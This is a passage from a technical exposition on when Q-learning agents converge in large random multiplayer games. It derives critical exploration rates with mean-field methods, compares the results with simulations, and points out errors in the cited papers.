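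Physicists call the set of all games this procedure can produce an ensemble. The aim is to predict how learning will go in a typical game from the ensemble, using only p, c and T. Sanders and colleagues compare this approach to using the Reynolds number, which engineers use to judge whether a fluid will flow smoothly or turbulently without solving the equations of motion.

The normal distribution is the least informative choice once the mean, variance and correlation are fixed. Chan and colleagues expect many other distributions with the same three values to give the same results, as happens with large random matrices. Independence between outcomes is a stronger restriction. In a real pricing game, a slightly higher price usually changes profits only slightly, but in a random game the payoffs at neighbouring outcomes are unrelated. Games with structure, such as the zero-sum networks discussed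 earlier, can therefore behave very differently from a typical random game with the same c.

### The unit of exploration

If a player's opponents all choose uniformly at random among their actions, each of the N^(p−1) combinations of their actions is equally likely. The expected payoff of each of the player's own actions is then the average of N^(p−1) independent numbers with variance 1, which has standard deviation N^(−(p−1)/2). With ten actions per player, expected payoffs typically vary by about 0.32 in a two-player game, but only by about 0.01 in a five-player game.

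If agents kept the same ratio α/β while the game grew, these shrinking differences would soon have no effect on them, and they would all play evenly. Sanders and colleagues therefore express exploration in units of the standard deviation just derived. In what follows, T is the exploration rate in these units, and T_raw is the plain ratio α/β from the earlier sections:

T_raw = T · N^(−(p−1)/2)

Chan and colleagues use the same units, but they swap the labels for the scaled and unscaled rates in their printed conversion. Anyone applying their thresholds should check the direction of the conversion against the payoff differences.

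From here on, x is N times the probability of an action, so the average x is 1, and an action with x = 3 is three times as likely as average. This rescaling adds the same constant, ln N, to ln x for every action, so it has no effect on learning.

### Replacing many actions by one

In a large game, an action's expected payoff is a sum of many small random terms, so by the central limit theorem it is close to normally distributed, whatever the details of the game. A single equation for one representative action, whose payoff is a random signal, can therefore replace the pN coupled equations of the Q-learning dynamics. The signal's statistics depend on how the opponents play, and the opponents follow the same equation, so those statistics must be consistent with the behaviour the signal produces.

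The formal version of this argument uses a generating functional, an expression that contains the probability of every possible path of learning and whose derivatives give the averages and correlations along those paths. One can average it exactly over normally distributed payoffs. The result has N in an exponent, so the point where the exponent is stationary dominates as N grows, and that point yields the equation for the representative action. Physicists developed the technique for disordered magnets, and Opper and Diederich applied it to the replicator equation around 1990. Galla's *Generating-functional analysis of random Lotka-Volterra systems* (2024) is a step-by-step guide to the method for a closely related model from ecology.

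The equation that Sanders and colleagues obtain is

(1/x) dx/dt = η(t) + c(p−1) ∫ G(t,t′) C(t,t′)^(p−2) x(t′) dt′ − T ln x − ρ(t)

The term T ln x is the pull of exploration towards even play, and ρ(t) keeps the average of x at 1. The random payoff signal η(t) has mean zero, and its correlation between times t and t′ is C(t,t′)^(p−1), where C(t,t′) is the average of x(t)x(t′). The power is p−1 because an expected payoff contains the product of p−1 opponents' probabilities.

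The integral describes feedback. When a player chooses an action more often, the opponents' payoffs change, they adjust their strategies, and this changes the action's payoff. G(t,t′) measures how strongly x at time t responds to a small payoff change at an earlier time t′. If c is negative, outcomes where the action gives the player a high payoff tend to give the opponents low payoffs, so the opponents move away from them. The action's payoff then falls, which discourages the player from choosing it. At c = 0 the opponents' adjustments help the player as often as they hurt, so the feedback cancels out.

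Finding the threshold now takes two steps. The first is to look for a fixed point, where x is constant in time but still differs between actions. The second is to disturb that point slightly and see whether the disturbance dies out.

### The uncorrelated case

With c = 0 both steps need only elementary algebra. Let q be the average of x² at the resting point. It equals 1 if players choose all actions equally often, and grows as they concentrate on fewer actions. The payoff signal is now a constant for each action, with variance q^(p−1), so it can be written as η = q^((p−1)/2) z, where z is a standard normal random number. Setting dx/dt to zero gives

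ln x = (q^((p−1)/2) z − ρ)/T

The logarithm of x is therefore normally distributed across actions, with standard deviation s = q^((p−1)/2)/T. For a variable of this kind, the average of x is exp(−ρ/T + s²/2). This must equal 1, so ρ/T = s²/2. The average of x² is exp(−2ρ/T + 2s²), which then simplifies to exp(s²). But the average of x² is q by definition, so

q = exp(q^(p−1)/T²)

Under this condition, the players' expected payoffs and strategies are consistent with each other. More concentrated strategies make expected payoffs more unequal, which in turn makes strategies more concentrated.

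For the second step, suppose a lasting disturbance shifts the opponents' values of x by small random amounts with mean square v. A shift by one opponent changes the variance of the payoffs by q^(p−2)v, because the other p−2 opponents each still contribute a factor q. The p−1 opponents shift independently, so their contributions add up to (p−1)q^(p−2)v. A payoff change of δ moves ln x by δ/T and therefore moves x by xδ/T. The player's own shift then has mean square

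(p−1) q^(p−1) v / T²

If this is smaller than v, the disturbance shrinks each time it passes from player to player. Brief disturbances shrink faster than lasting ones, since strategies don't have time to respond to them fully. The resting point is therefore stable if

(p−1) q^(p−1) < T²

The first condition can be rewritten as ln q = q^(p−1)/T², which turns the second into ln q < 1/(p−1). At the boundary q^(p−1) equals e, and so T² = e(p−1). The critical exploration rate is

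T = √(e(p−1))

which is about 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three and 3.30 for five.

In a two-player example with T = 2, the first condition, q = exp(q/4), has two solutions, q ≈ 1.43 and q ≈ 8.61. Each round multiplies the mean square of a disturbance by about 0.36 at the first solution and about 2.15 at the second, so only the first is stable. As T falls, the two solutions move towards each other and meet at q = e when T ≈ 1.65. For smaller T the equation has no solution, so the stable resting point disappears at the same value of T at which it loses stability.

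The stability condition requires T to exceed √(p−1) times q^((p−1)/2), the standard deviation of expected payoffs across a player's actions. The square root appears because the opponents' independent influences partly cancel, whereas the influence bound has to cover the case where all influences act in the same direction.

### Which starts the threshold covers

The calculation assumes that the starting probabilities of all actions come from the same distribution, so each player begins with probability spread over many actions. It does not cover players who start committed to one action, and for them the result can be different even above the threshold.

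In an uncorrelated random game, an outcome has probability 1/Nᵖ of being a pure Nash equilibrium, because every player's action must be the best of N. There are Nᵖ outcomes, so these games have one pure equilibrium on average. With two players, 1,000 actions each and T = 2, T is above the critical value of 1.65 but is only 0.063 in raw units. Suppose this game has a pure equilibrium in which each player's action has a payoff 0.3 higher than the next best one. Players who start there will keep choosing those actions more than 95% of the time, while players who start by choosing all actions about equally often will settle at the spread-out resting point.

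So above the critical exploration rate of a large random game, the outcome of learning doesn't depend on the starting strategies, provided they are reasonably mixed. Simulations that draw random starting strategies in large games will rarely find the other points. A bound that holds for every start must also exclude those points, which helps explain why such bounds are much higher. With two players and 50 actions each, the largest effect of one player's switch on any of the other's payoffs is around 6, so the influence bound requires T_raw to be above 6, or above 3 with the correction derived earlier. The typical threshold is 1.65/√50, or about 0.23.

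### Competitive games

When c is negative, the feedback resists changes in strategy and lowers the threshold. The equations no longer have a closed-form solution, so Sanders and colleagues solve them numerically, but the behaviour at low exploration can still be worked out exactly.

Suppose an action's payoff rises permanently by a small amount δ. Let yδ be the resulting change in x, and let χ be the average of y over all actions. With feedback,

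y = 1 / (T/x + |c|(p−1)q^(p−2)χ)

and a disturbance changes its mean square by the factor (p−1)q^(p−2)⟨y²⟩ per round, where ⟨y²⟩ is the average of y². Since T/x is positive, y is always below 1/(|c|(p−1)q^(p−2)χ). The average of y² is then less than this limit times the average of y, which is χ. Multiplying out, nearly everything cancels, and the factor is always below 1/|c|. It approaches 1/|c| as T falls to zero.

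In a two-player zero-sum game, |c| is 1, so the factor stays below 1 at any positive T and the resting point is always stable. This agrees with the exact theorem for zero-sum games built from pairs. With more players, c can't reach −1. In a zero-sum game with p ≥ 3 players, |c| is 1/(p−1), so the factor exceeds 1 once T is low enough, and the threshold is positive. Solving the equations of Sanders and colleagues numerically gives a threshold of about 0.95 for three players and 2.4 for five.

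The gap between zero-sum and uncorrelated games closes as players join. The total strength of the feedback, c(p−1), is −1 in every zero-sum game, however many players there are, while the disturbances come from p−1 opponents. In an appendix to their preprint, Sanders and colleagues show that for very large p the feedback stops mattering, and the threshold is close to √(e(p−1)) for all competitive games. This is less surprising than it may sound. A zero-sum game with 101 players has a payoff correlation of −0.01, so any two players' interests are almost unrelated. (If the payoffs are positively correlated, the threshold is higher than √(e(p−1)).)

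### What "more players need more exploration" means

The table gives the thresholds in both kinds of unit. The last column shows how strongly players still respond to payoffs at the uncorrelated threshold by comparing an action whose expected payoff is one standard deviation above average with one whose expected payoff is average.

| Players p | Threshold T, zero-sum | Threshold T, uncorrelated | Threshold T_raw, uncorrelated, N = 10 | How many times as often players choose the better action |
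|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.65 | 0.52 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.33 | 0.23 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.30 | 0.033 | 1.6 |

In raw units the threshold is √(e(p−1)) · N^(−(p−1)/2), which falls with every added player if N is at least 3. Agents who keep the same α and β can therefore start to converge when more players join. For example, suppose each player has ten actions and T_raw = 0.3. With two players, T is 0.95, below the threshold of 1.65. With three, T is 3, above the threshold of 2.33. With five, T is 30 and learning converges easily, but only because the agents hardly respond to payoffs. They choose the better action in the last column 3% more often than an average one.

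In random games, more players need more exploration only relative to the payoff differences they face. For learning to settle, an agent in a larger group has to respond less sharply to a payoff advantage of typical size, and so give up more of its value. With α/β fixed, however, adding players makes learning more likely to settle. Neither trend holds for every kind of game. In the all-pairs matching game of the previous section, the raw threshold rises with p because each new partner adds to the stakes.

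Sanders and colleagues find that the range of T in which learning fails to settle grows like √(p−1), and their main conclusion is that chaos is the norm in complicated games with many players. In their preprint they go further, writing that with negatively correlated payoffs and very many players, behaviour "will never settle down on an equilibrium". That follows if T stays fixed in scaled units while p grows without limit. But the threshold is finite for any given number of players, and at the five-player threshold agents can still noticeably favour better actions.

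### Testing the theory on small games

The theory describes games with infinitely many actions, but simulations with several players can't come close to that. Sanders and colleagues simulated games with two, three, four and five players, using N = 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions, respectively. Each game had about 5,000 payoffs, which was roughly the most they could compute.

At each combination of T and c, they did 500 runs from random starts, each for up to 500,000 steps, and checked the strategies every 10,000 steps. They counted a run as settled if no probability had varied by more than 1% since the last check, and as a cycle if the strategies kept returning to within 0.1% of an earlier state. They labelled all other runs chaotic.

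With two players and 50 actions, the simulated boundary was close to the predicted one. With five players and four actions, the prediction had roughly the right shape but was consistently too high, so learning settled at lower exploration rates than predicted. Sanders and colleagues attribute this to the small number of actions. To test this, they kept two players and varied the number of actions, N. As N increased, the agreement improved and the change from always settling to never settling became more abrupt. The unstable region also grew, and began to level off at around 50 actions. Chan and colleagues also found that the theory overestimates the threshold in small games, especially when c is close to zero.

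The two-player case allows stricter tests. Galla and Farmer compared the predicted distribution of action probabilities at the resting point with simulations and found good agreement, even though the distribution is far from normal. They also compared the entropy of the strategies, using 100 actions and 100 random games, and saw only small deviations near the threshold. To locate the threshold, they gradually lowered T until more than half of ten random games failed to settle within 15,000 steps. The measured thresholds match the predicted curve well. Some runs they counted as failures might have settled later, which would make the measured thresholds slightly too high.

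For games with many players and many actions, the evidence for the threshold is mostly the calculation itself. A designer with five agents and four actions each can treat √(e(p−1)), where p is the number of players, as a cautious estimate of the threshold for an uncorrelated random game. This gives about 3.30, which in raw units is 3.30/16, or about 0.21, for payoffs with a standard deviation of 1.

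### Cycles, chaos and bursts

The theory locates the threshold but can't describe what happens below it, so everything known about that region comes from simulations. In competitive games, Sanders and colleagues found limit cycles in a narrow band just below the settled region and mostly chaos at lower exploration rates. They illustrate the sequence with random games of three players, 20 actions each and c = −0.25:

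| T | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 2 | Settles quickly |
| 0.76 | Limit cycle with a long period and a complicated shape |
| 0.74 | Chaos that involves only a few independent directions of movement |
| 0.2 | Chaos that involves many directions |

In the last case, the probability of a single action varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

The dimension of the chaos measures how many independent quantities are needed to describe the motion. Galla and Farmer estimated it from the rates at which neighbouring paths separate. With two players and 50 actions each, strategies can move in 98 dimensions. The estimated dimension was highest when agents had very long memories and c was about −0.6, and Galla and Farmer say they don't understand why it peaks there. The dimension generally rose with the number of actions, and Sanders and colleagues found that it also tends to rise with the number of players.

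Long transients make these categories less certain. In one three-player game with T = 0.2 and slightly positive correlation (c = 0.05), strategies looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly stopped changing. Since any run labelled chaotic might do the same if simulated for longer, Sanders and colleagues also measured how fast neighbouring paths separate. These measurements had numerical problems, but they support the conclusion that most of the unsettled behaviour in competitive games is chaos.

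The players' total payoff also fluctuates in the chaotic region, except in exactly zero-sum games, where it is constant. The fluctuations come in bursts separated by calm periods. Financial markets show the same pattern, known as clustered volatility, and Galla and Farmer suggest it may be a general feature of complicated games rather than specific to markets. The clustering was stronger with three or more players. Sanders and colleagues suspect it comes from actions moving in and out of use, but they did not test this.

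The simulations resemble markets only partly, because the frequency of large payoff changes falls off exponentially with their size in the simulations but much more slowly, as a power law, in markets. Sanders and colleagues suggest that this is because real traders have memories of many different lengths, while all the simulated agents forget at the same rate.

Galla and Farmer also argue that people may learn in or near the chaotic region, because the laboratory estimate of α/β mentioned earlier is low. The comparison is rough, since the ratio also depends on the scale of the payoffs in those experiments.

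### Other ways of learning

Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable, so that any learning rule would end in high-dimensional chaos. If play follows a cycle or a low-dimensional pattern, an observant player could collect data, predict the opponent and do better. In high-dimensional chaos, no realistic amount of data would be enough to make such predictions.

Some evidence suggests that softmax Q-learning is not the only learning rule that fails to converge in such games. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, studied six well-known learning rules in random games. They looked at best-reply cycles, in which players who keep switching to their best action return to where they began. The presence of these cycles predicted that the six rules would fail to converge, and the cycles dominate in complicated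 and competitive games.

The threshold isn't universal. Under the simplest learning rule, players take turns switching to the best action against what the others are currently doing. Wiese and Heinrich (2021), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, show that the share of random games in which this process converges falls to zero as the number of players or actions grows. But according to *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026), the order of play can reverse this result. If the next player to move is chosen at random and the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, as about 63% of large uncorrelated games do, the probability of reaching one approaches 1 as players are added.

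## Why full coordination needs about twice the exploration of a many-player zero-sum game

In a large random game with uncorrelated payoffs, agents reach the same resting point from every reasonably mixed start once T exceeds √(e(p−1)). Positively correlated payoffs raise this threshold. Chan and colleagues found that with many players the critical exploration rate is close to

T = (1 + c)√(e(p−1))

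where the unit of T is again the typical payoff difference between two actions. Identical payoffs (c = 1) therefore double the uncorrelated threshold. In a zero-sum game with many players, c is close to zero, so the threshold is almost the same as in an uncorrelated game. That is where the factor of two comes from.

### Why the earlier calculation stopped at zero correlation

Sanders and colleagues derived the equation for a representative action at every value of c, but could solve it only for competitive and uncorrelated games. At a resting point where x is positive, the equation becomes

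T ln x − Ax = η − ρ

Here x is the action's probability relative to the average, η is its random payoff signal, and ρ keeps the average of x at 1. The opponents' feedback has strength A = c(p−1)q^(p−2)χ, where q is the average of x² and χ is the average response of x to a small lasting change in payoff.

If c is negative, A is negative too, and the left side rises steadily from minus infinity to infinity as x grows, so every payoff signal matches exactly one x. If c is positive, the left side rises only until x = T/A and then falls, so a signal below the peak matches two values of x and a signal above it matches none. Sanders and colleagues report that their procedure fails for positive c.

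When c is positive and a player uses an action more, the opponents tend to move towards outcomes where that action pays well. This feedback grows in proportion to x, while the opposing pull of exploration grows only with the logarithm of x. If the payoff signal is strong enough, payoffs outweigh exploration at every x, so the equation has no solution and the player keeps using the action more. The action's probability eventually rises far above 1/N, where the equation no longer applies.

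Very few actions have such strong signals when T is high. In a two-player game with c = 0.5 and T = 3, the numerically computed peak is at about 17 times the average probability. Only an action whose signal is more than five standard deviations above average would pass this peak.

### Asymptotic extinction

The equation above leaves out x = 0, which always solves the full equation because x multiplies everything else in it. Chan and colleagues closed the gap by using x = 0 for signals above the peak. For signals below it, they use the smaller of the two positive solutions.

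They call an action with x = 0 asymptotically extinct. Its probability is positive in any finite game but shrinks faster than 1/N as the number of actions grows. Galla and Farmer had considered a similar step for two players, but did not pursue it because no action's probability fell to zero in their finite simulations.

Near the critical exploration rate, the calculated share of extinct actions is about 0.01% to 1%. This share falls steeply as the exploration rate T rises. With two players and c = 0.5, the critical rate is 2.51, and at T = 3 Chan and colleagues expect only about one action in 100 million to be extinct.

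With these solutions, the resting point is stable if

(p−1) q^(p−2) · φ · ⟨(T/x − A)⁻²⟩ < 1

where φ is the share of actions that survive and the angle brackets again mean an average over actions. The quantity 1/(T/x − A) is how far x moves per unit change in payoff, so the condition still requires disturbances to shrink as they pass from player to player. Sanders and colleagues have the same condition without φ. The new factor removes extinct actions, which pass on no disturbance. Since φ is nearly always above 0.99, it hardly changes the threshold. The extinction assumption matters mainly because it makes the equations solvable.

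Strictly speaking, no exploration rate meets this condition when c is positive, because actions just below the peak respond so strongly to payoffs that the average squared response is infinite. But that average grows only logarithmically as the calculation includes actions closer to the peak, so a numerical solution gives a sensible threshold if such actions are very rare. When their share is near 1%, the result may depend on how finely the calculation samples the payoff signals.

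### Do actions really die out?

The extinct actions in this solution are the ones with the best payoff signals. This is hard to reconcile with softmax learning, because at any QRE a player chooses actions with higher expected payoffs more often, so in a finite game these actions can't be the rare ones. It seems more likely that the player ends up choosing one of them most of the time and the others rarely. The agents would then settle at a concentrated resting point, which the equation for a representative action does not describe.

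Chan and colleagues looked for extinction in simulations of two-player games with up to 320 actions. In uncorrelated games, the probabilities of the least-used 0.5% of actions fell towards zero as N grew at T = 1.79, but not at T = 2.2. With c = 0.5 and N = 320, some actions had probabilities near zero at T = 2.6, but none did at T = 3. These results are consistent with extinction occurring only near the critical rate.

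They are weaker evidence than they appear, because the prediction for uncorrelated games contains an algebra error. Chan and colleagues calculate that extinction occurs at c = 0 whenever T is below √(3e(p−1)/2), which is about 2.02 for two players. One step of the derivation uses a constant where its square should appear. Correcting this lowers the limit to √(e(p−1)), or about 1.65 for two players, which is the critical exploration rate. The corrected theory therefore predicts no extinction at T = 1.79.

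The rare actions could instead come from concentrated resting points. If a run ends with almost all the probability on one action, the other 319 are close to zero. Chan and colleagues pooled the probabilities from 160 runs, so one or two such runs could put about 1% of all actions near zero. The pooled plots are consistent with both this explanation and extinction spread evenly over all the games.

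The final version of the paper, which Chan and colleagues published in April 2025, repeats the error at c = 0. It also gives the same formula for the share of actions that survive and the share that die out, but by the paper's own definition of extinction, the formula gives the share that survive.

### Where the factor 1 + c comes from

Chan and colleagues inferred the formula for the critical rate from their numerical solutions. They divided the threshold curve for each number of players by √(e(p−1)) and saw the curves approach the line 1 + c as p increased. They did not prove the formula for positive c, but a short calculation for large p gives the same result.

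With many players, the critical T is large and each player's strategy stays close to even play, so ln x is close to x − 1. The equation for the resting point then becomes linear. If an action's payoff rises permanently by δ, its x rises by δ/D, where

D = T − A

is the pull towards even play that remains after the feedback. Two relations from the uncorrelated case carry over, with D in place of T:

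- The payoff signal has variance q^(p−1), so x has variance q^(p−1)/D². Since the average of x is 1, this variance also equals q − 1.
- A disturbance shrinks if (p−1)q^(p−1)/D² is below 1. (For large p, q is so close to 1 that q^(p−2) and q^(p−1) are almost equal.)

At the boundary, q is therefore 1 + 1/(p−1), and q^(p−1) is close to e. This gives D = √(e(p−1)) for every c. The average response χ is 1/D, so the feedback is

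A = c(p−1)e/D = c√(e(p−1))

Adding D and A gives T = (1 + c)√(e(p−1)).

In any large game, players pass random disturbances to one another, and exploration must supply a pull of √(e(p−1)) to damp them, whether or not the players' interests agree. When interests do agree, opponents' responses also reinforce each player's own changes in strategy, and exploration must offset that too. With identical payoffs, this reinforcement is as strong as the pull needed for damping, so the two parts of the sum are equal and the total doubles.

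This calculation ignores the actions with no positive solution, but they become vanishingly rare as the number of players grows. At the threshold with c = 1, the peak is at twice the average probability, while a typical action's probability differs from the average by only 1/√(p−1) of that average, or about 14% with 50 players.

The same factor appears in other large random systems. Chan and Galla derive it in closed form for many players who meet in pairs and have no built-in preference for either action. Chan and colleagues note a similar straight line in models of predators and prey.

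### Zero-sum games with many players

A zero-sum game with symmetric players has c = −1/(p−1), so the formula gives

T = (1 − 1/(p−1))√(e(p−1))

With two players the threshold is zero, as before. With 50 players, c is only about −0.02, so the opponents' responses do little to damp a player's changes in strategy, and nearly all the damping must come from exploration.

The threshold for identical payoffs is 2(p−1)/(p−2) times the threshold for zero-sum payoffs. The values in the table come from the large-p formula, so they are approximate for small p.

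| Players p | c in a zero-sum game | Threshold T, zero-sum | Threshold T, uncorrelated | Threshold T, identical payoffs | Identical payoffs ÷ zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | 1.17 | 2.33 | 4.66 | 4.00 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 2.47 | 3.30 | 6.59 | 2.67 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 4.40 | 4.95 | 9.89 | 2.25 |
| 50 | −0.02 | 11.3 | 11.5 | 23.1 | 2.04 |

The ratio is therefore about two only for large groups. It is higher for small groups and infinite for two players, because a two-player zero-sum game needs only a positive T, while the formula gives 3.30 for identical payoffs.

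The formula is already fairly accurate for small groups. For three players in a zero-sum game, the table gives a threshold of 1.17, compared with about 0.95 in the numerical results from the previous section. For five players, the values are 2.47 and about 2.4. For two players with c = 0.5, the formula gives 2.47, while Chan and colleagues calculate 2.51.

Since the unit of T depends only on p and N, the same ratios hold for the raw exploration rate α/β. With five players and ten actions each, the zero-sum and identical-payoff thresholds in the table correspond to raw rates of about 0.025 and 0.066.

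Chan and colleagues' published paper omits a minus sign in the correlation for a zero-sum game, giving it as 1/(p−1) instead of −1/(p−1). This doesn't affect the limit for many players, because both expressions tend to zero. For three players, however, the wrong sign would give a threshold of 3.50 instead of 1.17.

### Simulations with aligned payoffs

Chan and colleagues tested the theory on random games with two players and 50 actions each, three players and 12 actions each, and five players and 4 actions each. They tried values of T up to 6 and drew 40 games at each combination of T and c. They started each game from 100 random sets of strategies and followed each run for up to 5,000 units of time, or until the strategies had practically stopped changing. If all 100 end points lay within a relative distance of 0.01 of one another, they counted the game as having a single resting point.

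The share of games with a single resting point rose from low to high near the theoretical threshold. Agreement was worst near c = 0, which Chan and colleagues attribute to the small number of actions. Results also varied more from game to game with three and five players than with two.

These simulations had at most five players, but the claimed factor of two applies to large groups. The evidence for large groups consists of the equations and their numerical solutions. With five players, the formula puts the threshold above 6 once c exceeds about 0.82, so the tested range doesn't reach the predicted threshold for identical payoffs.

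A sample of 100 random starts can also miss resting points that few starts lead to, and games in which all players receive the same payoff have many possible resting points. A game with five players and four actions each has 1,024 outcomes. If their payoffs are independent with standard deviation 1, the best outcome has a payoff of about 3.2. The formula gives a threshold of 6.59, which is a raw rate of about 0.41. At that rate, players who start at the best outcome typically stay close to it, each choosing their action in that outcome more than 95% of the time.

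As in uncorrelated games, the critical exploration rate therefore covers only starts in which players spread their choices over many actions. Chan and colleagues write that above this rate, learning reaches the same equilibrium from every start. Their calculation tests only whether small disturbances of the spread-out resting point die away, so it does not establish this claim. A guarantee for every start needs far more exploration. In the five-player example, even the tighter version of the influence bound, δ(p−1)/2, requires a raw rate of about 11.

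### The two thresholds prevent different problems

Below the threshold, players with aligned interests typically settle at one of several resting points, while competing players may never settle. In Chan and colleagues' example of aligned interests, with three players, 20 actions and c = 0.25, the formula gives a threshold of 2.91. At T = 2.5, the players reached different resting points from two different starts in the same game.

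The change from one kind of behaviour to the other is gradual. Sanders and colleagues ran each of 20 games from 100 starting points at every setting. They found many distinct resting points when T was low and c was large. Limit cycles were very common when T was low and c was positive but small. They rarely saw lasting chaos with positive c.

In matching pennies, disturbances rotate instead of growing in one direction, and the same seems to happen in large competitive games. Chan and colleagues note that competitive games seem to lose stability through oscillations, even though the stability calculation derives the threshold from disturbances that don't oscillate. They don't resolve this discrepancy.

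If strategies only have to stop changing, the zero-sum game needs more exploration than full coordination. Players with identical payoffs are in a potential game, so their strategies settle at any positive T, while a zero-sum game with 50 players needs a T of around 11.3.

### What a single outcome costs

Chan and colleagues suggest the critical rate as a reasonable choice of T because it is the lowest rate that keeps the agents from ending at a bad equilibrium. They add that a designer might prefer the rate that maximises either the total payoff or the worst-off player's payoff, and they leave both as open problems.

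In random games with identical payoffs, that protection is expensive. The theory gives each player's average payoff at the spread-out resting point, in the same units as T, as

q^(p−1)χ(1 + c(p−1))

This is always zero in a zero-sum game. When all players have identical payoffs, its value at the threshold is close to p√(e/(p−1)) for a large number of players p. With five players and four actions each, this is about 4.1, or 0.26 in raw payoff.

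The same game has 64 pure Nash equilibria on average, by the earlier count of peaks. Each has the highest of 16 random payoffs, which averages about 1.8. So the typical equilibrium that agents could get stuck in at low exploration has a payoff around seven times that of the single resting point at the critical rate. Agents in such a game would usually get higher payoffs by exploring less, even if they couldn't control which equilibrium they reached.

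## Many agents playing two-player games with one another

In the random games of the last two sections, each player had many actions and every payoff depended on the whole group's choices. A game can also be large because it has many players who have only two actions each and meet in pairs. For random games of this kind, the critical exploration rate is

T = (1 + c)σ/2

where σ measures the total strength of a player's interactions and c is the payoff correlation within each pair. This c can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, however many players there are. At c = −1 any positive T is enough, even in a group of thousands.

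### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game

Garnier-Brun and colleagues named their game after a model of disordered magnets that the physicists David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick published in 1975. Each atom points up or down, and each pair has a random tendency to point the same way or opposite ways. In the game, each player chooses between two actions and uses the same one against every other player. The choice might be whether to buy or sell a stock, or which of two rooms to sit in when some people get along and others don't. If three people all dislike one another, two of them must share a room, so no arrangement suits everyone.

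In Chan and Galla's game, when players i and j meet, i receives A_ij/2 if their actions match and −A_ij/2 if they don't. Player j likewise receives A_ji/2 or −A_ji/2. If A_ij and A_ji are both positive, the pair plays the game of Heads and Tails from the first section. If both are negative, each player does better by choosing the opposite of the other's action. If the signs differ, one player wants to match and the other doesn't, as in matching pennies.

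Chan and Galla draw these numbers once from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/(p−1). The correlation between A_ij and A_ji is c, and different pairs are independent. If all the other players have settled on definite actions, the payoff gap between player i's two actions is a sum of p−1 random terms. This sum has standard deviation σ, so σ is the typical size of the gap.

### Deriving the critical rate

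As before, let zᵢ be player i's log-odds for its first action. The Q-learning dynamics are

dzᵢ/dt = Σⱼ A_ij tanh(zⱼ/2) − T·zᵢ

Even play, with every zᵢ at zero, is always a resting point. Near it tanh(zⱼ/2) is close to zⱼ/2, which gives

dzᵢ/dt ≈ ½ Σⱼ A_ij zⱼ − T·zᵢ

Each eigenvalue μ of the matrix A corresponds to a pattern of deviations from even play across the group. The pattern grows at a rate equal to the real part of μ/2 − T and rotates at a speed equal to the imaginary part. Even play is stable if every pattern shrinks, so T must exceed half the largest real part of any eigenvalue.

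For a large random table, the elliptic law gives that largest real part. The eigenvalues spread evenly over an ellipse in the complex plane that extends (1+c)σ from zero along the real axis and (1−c)σ along the imaginary axis, so the critical rate is (1+c)σ/2. *Spectral properties of Random Matrices* (2026) traces the law to work by Sommers, Crisanti, Sompolinsky and Stein in 1988. *The Elliptic Law* (2012) proves it for a broad class of random tables, including ones whose entries aren't normally distributed.

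The law locates the bulk of the eigenvalues, but a single one outside the ellipse could still make even play unstable. Chan and Galla get the same threshold by following one representative player, as in the calculations for large random games. As in those games, the threshold value of 2T is the sum of two parts, σ to damp disturbances and cσ to offset reinforcement. (Chan and Galla's appendix misprints the largest eigenvalue, dividing σ by 1 + c instead of multiplying, but the final formula is correct.) Garnier-Brun and colleagues had already found the same threshold in different units.

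The formula applies to small deviations from even play. The condition T > κ/2, from the section on arbitrary games, guarantees convergence from every starting point, where κ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries (A_ij + A_ji)/2. In a large group, κ is close to σ√(2(1+c)), so the guarantee requires T above about σ√((1+c)/2).

| c | Reach of eigenvalues, real axis | Reach of eigenvalues, imaginary axis | Critical rate for small deviations | Rate that covers every start |
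|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2σ | 0 | σ | σ |
| 0.5 | 1.5σ | 0.5σ | 0.75σ | 0.87σ |
| 0 | σ | σ | 0.5σ | 0.71σ |
| −0.5 | 0.5σ | 1.5σ | 0.25σ | 0.5σ |
| −1 | 0 | 2σ | 0 | 0 |

In random games with many actions, guaranteeing convergence from every starting point required far more exploration than the threshold at which learning typically converges. When many agents play two-player games with one another, these two exploration rates are much closer, and they are equal when every pair's interests are fully aligned.

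At c = −1, A_ji = −A_ij. The eigenvalues of such a table are purely imaginary for any number of players, so payoffs only rotate the players' leans, and any positive T makes the leans decay to zero. This agrees with the theorem for zero-sum games built from pairs.

The ellipse may also explain why competitive games seem to lose stability through oscillations, a question Chan and colleagues left unresolved. The ellipse's rightmost point lies on the real axis, so the first pattern to become unstable doesn't oscillate. But when c is close to −1, the ellipse is tall and thin, so many oscillating patterns become unstable once T falls slightly further. At c = −0.9, the critical rate is 0.05σ. If T is 10% below that, the growth rates are at most 0.005σ, while some of the growing patterns oscillate at about 80 times that rate.

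### Below the critical rate

The formula matches Chan and Galla's simulations of 100 players, described in the first section. Above the predicted threshold, learning nearly always reached a single resting point. Below it, learning mostly ended at one of several resting points when c was clearly positive, but mostly failed to settle when c was negative or close to zero.

The number of resting points helps explain this difference. At c = 1 and T near zero, Garnier-Brun and colleagues estimate that a game with p players has roughly e^(0.2p) resting points, which is several hundred million for 100 players. The exponent falls as c falls and reaches zero at c = 0. When c is negative and the group is very large, even play is the only Nash equilibrium. They conjecture that it is also the only resting point at positive T, and their counts in groups of 40 support this. If so, the players have no stable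 resting point once even play becomes unstable.

Learners can also fail to reach resting points that exist. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that in very large groups with T near zero, strategies kept changing chaotically unless c was above about 0.8. Smaller groups settled more easily, and some runs with 128 players came to rest even at c = 0. The range of c in which Chan and Galla found several resting points may therefore shrink as groups grow. Their classification could also obscure some unsettled runs, because it counts a game as having several resting points if its runs end at more than one, even if other runs never settle.

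At c = 1, the best possible arrangement gives players an average payoff of about 0.76σ. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that agents with long memories and almost no exploration reach about 0.70σ, compared with about 0.51σ at a typical equilibrium. Agents who explore enough to have a single resting point end up choosing each action equally often, which gives an average payoff of zero. A small amount of exploration raised the average payoff by helping agents leave poor equilibria, but larger amounts lowered it.

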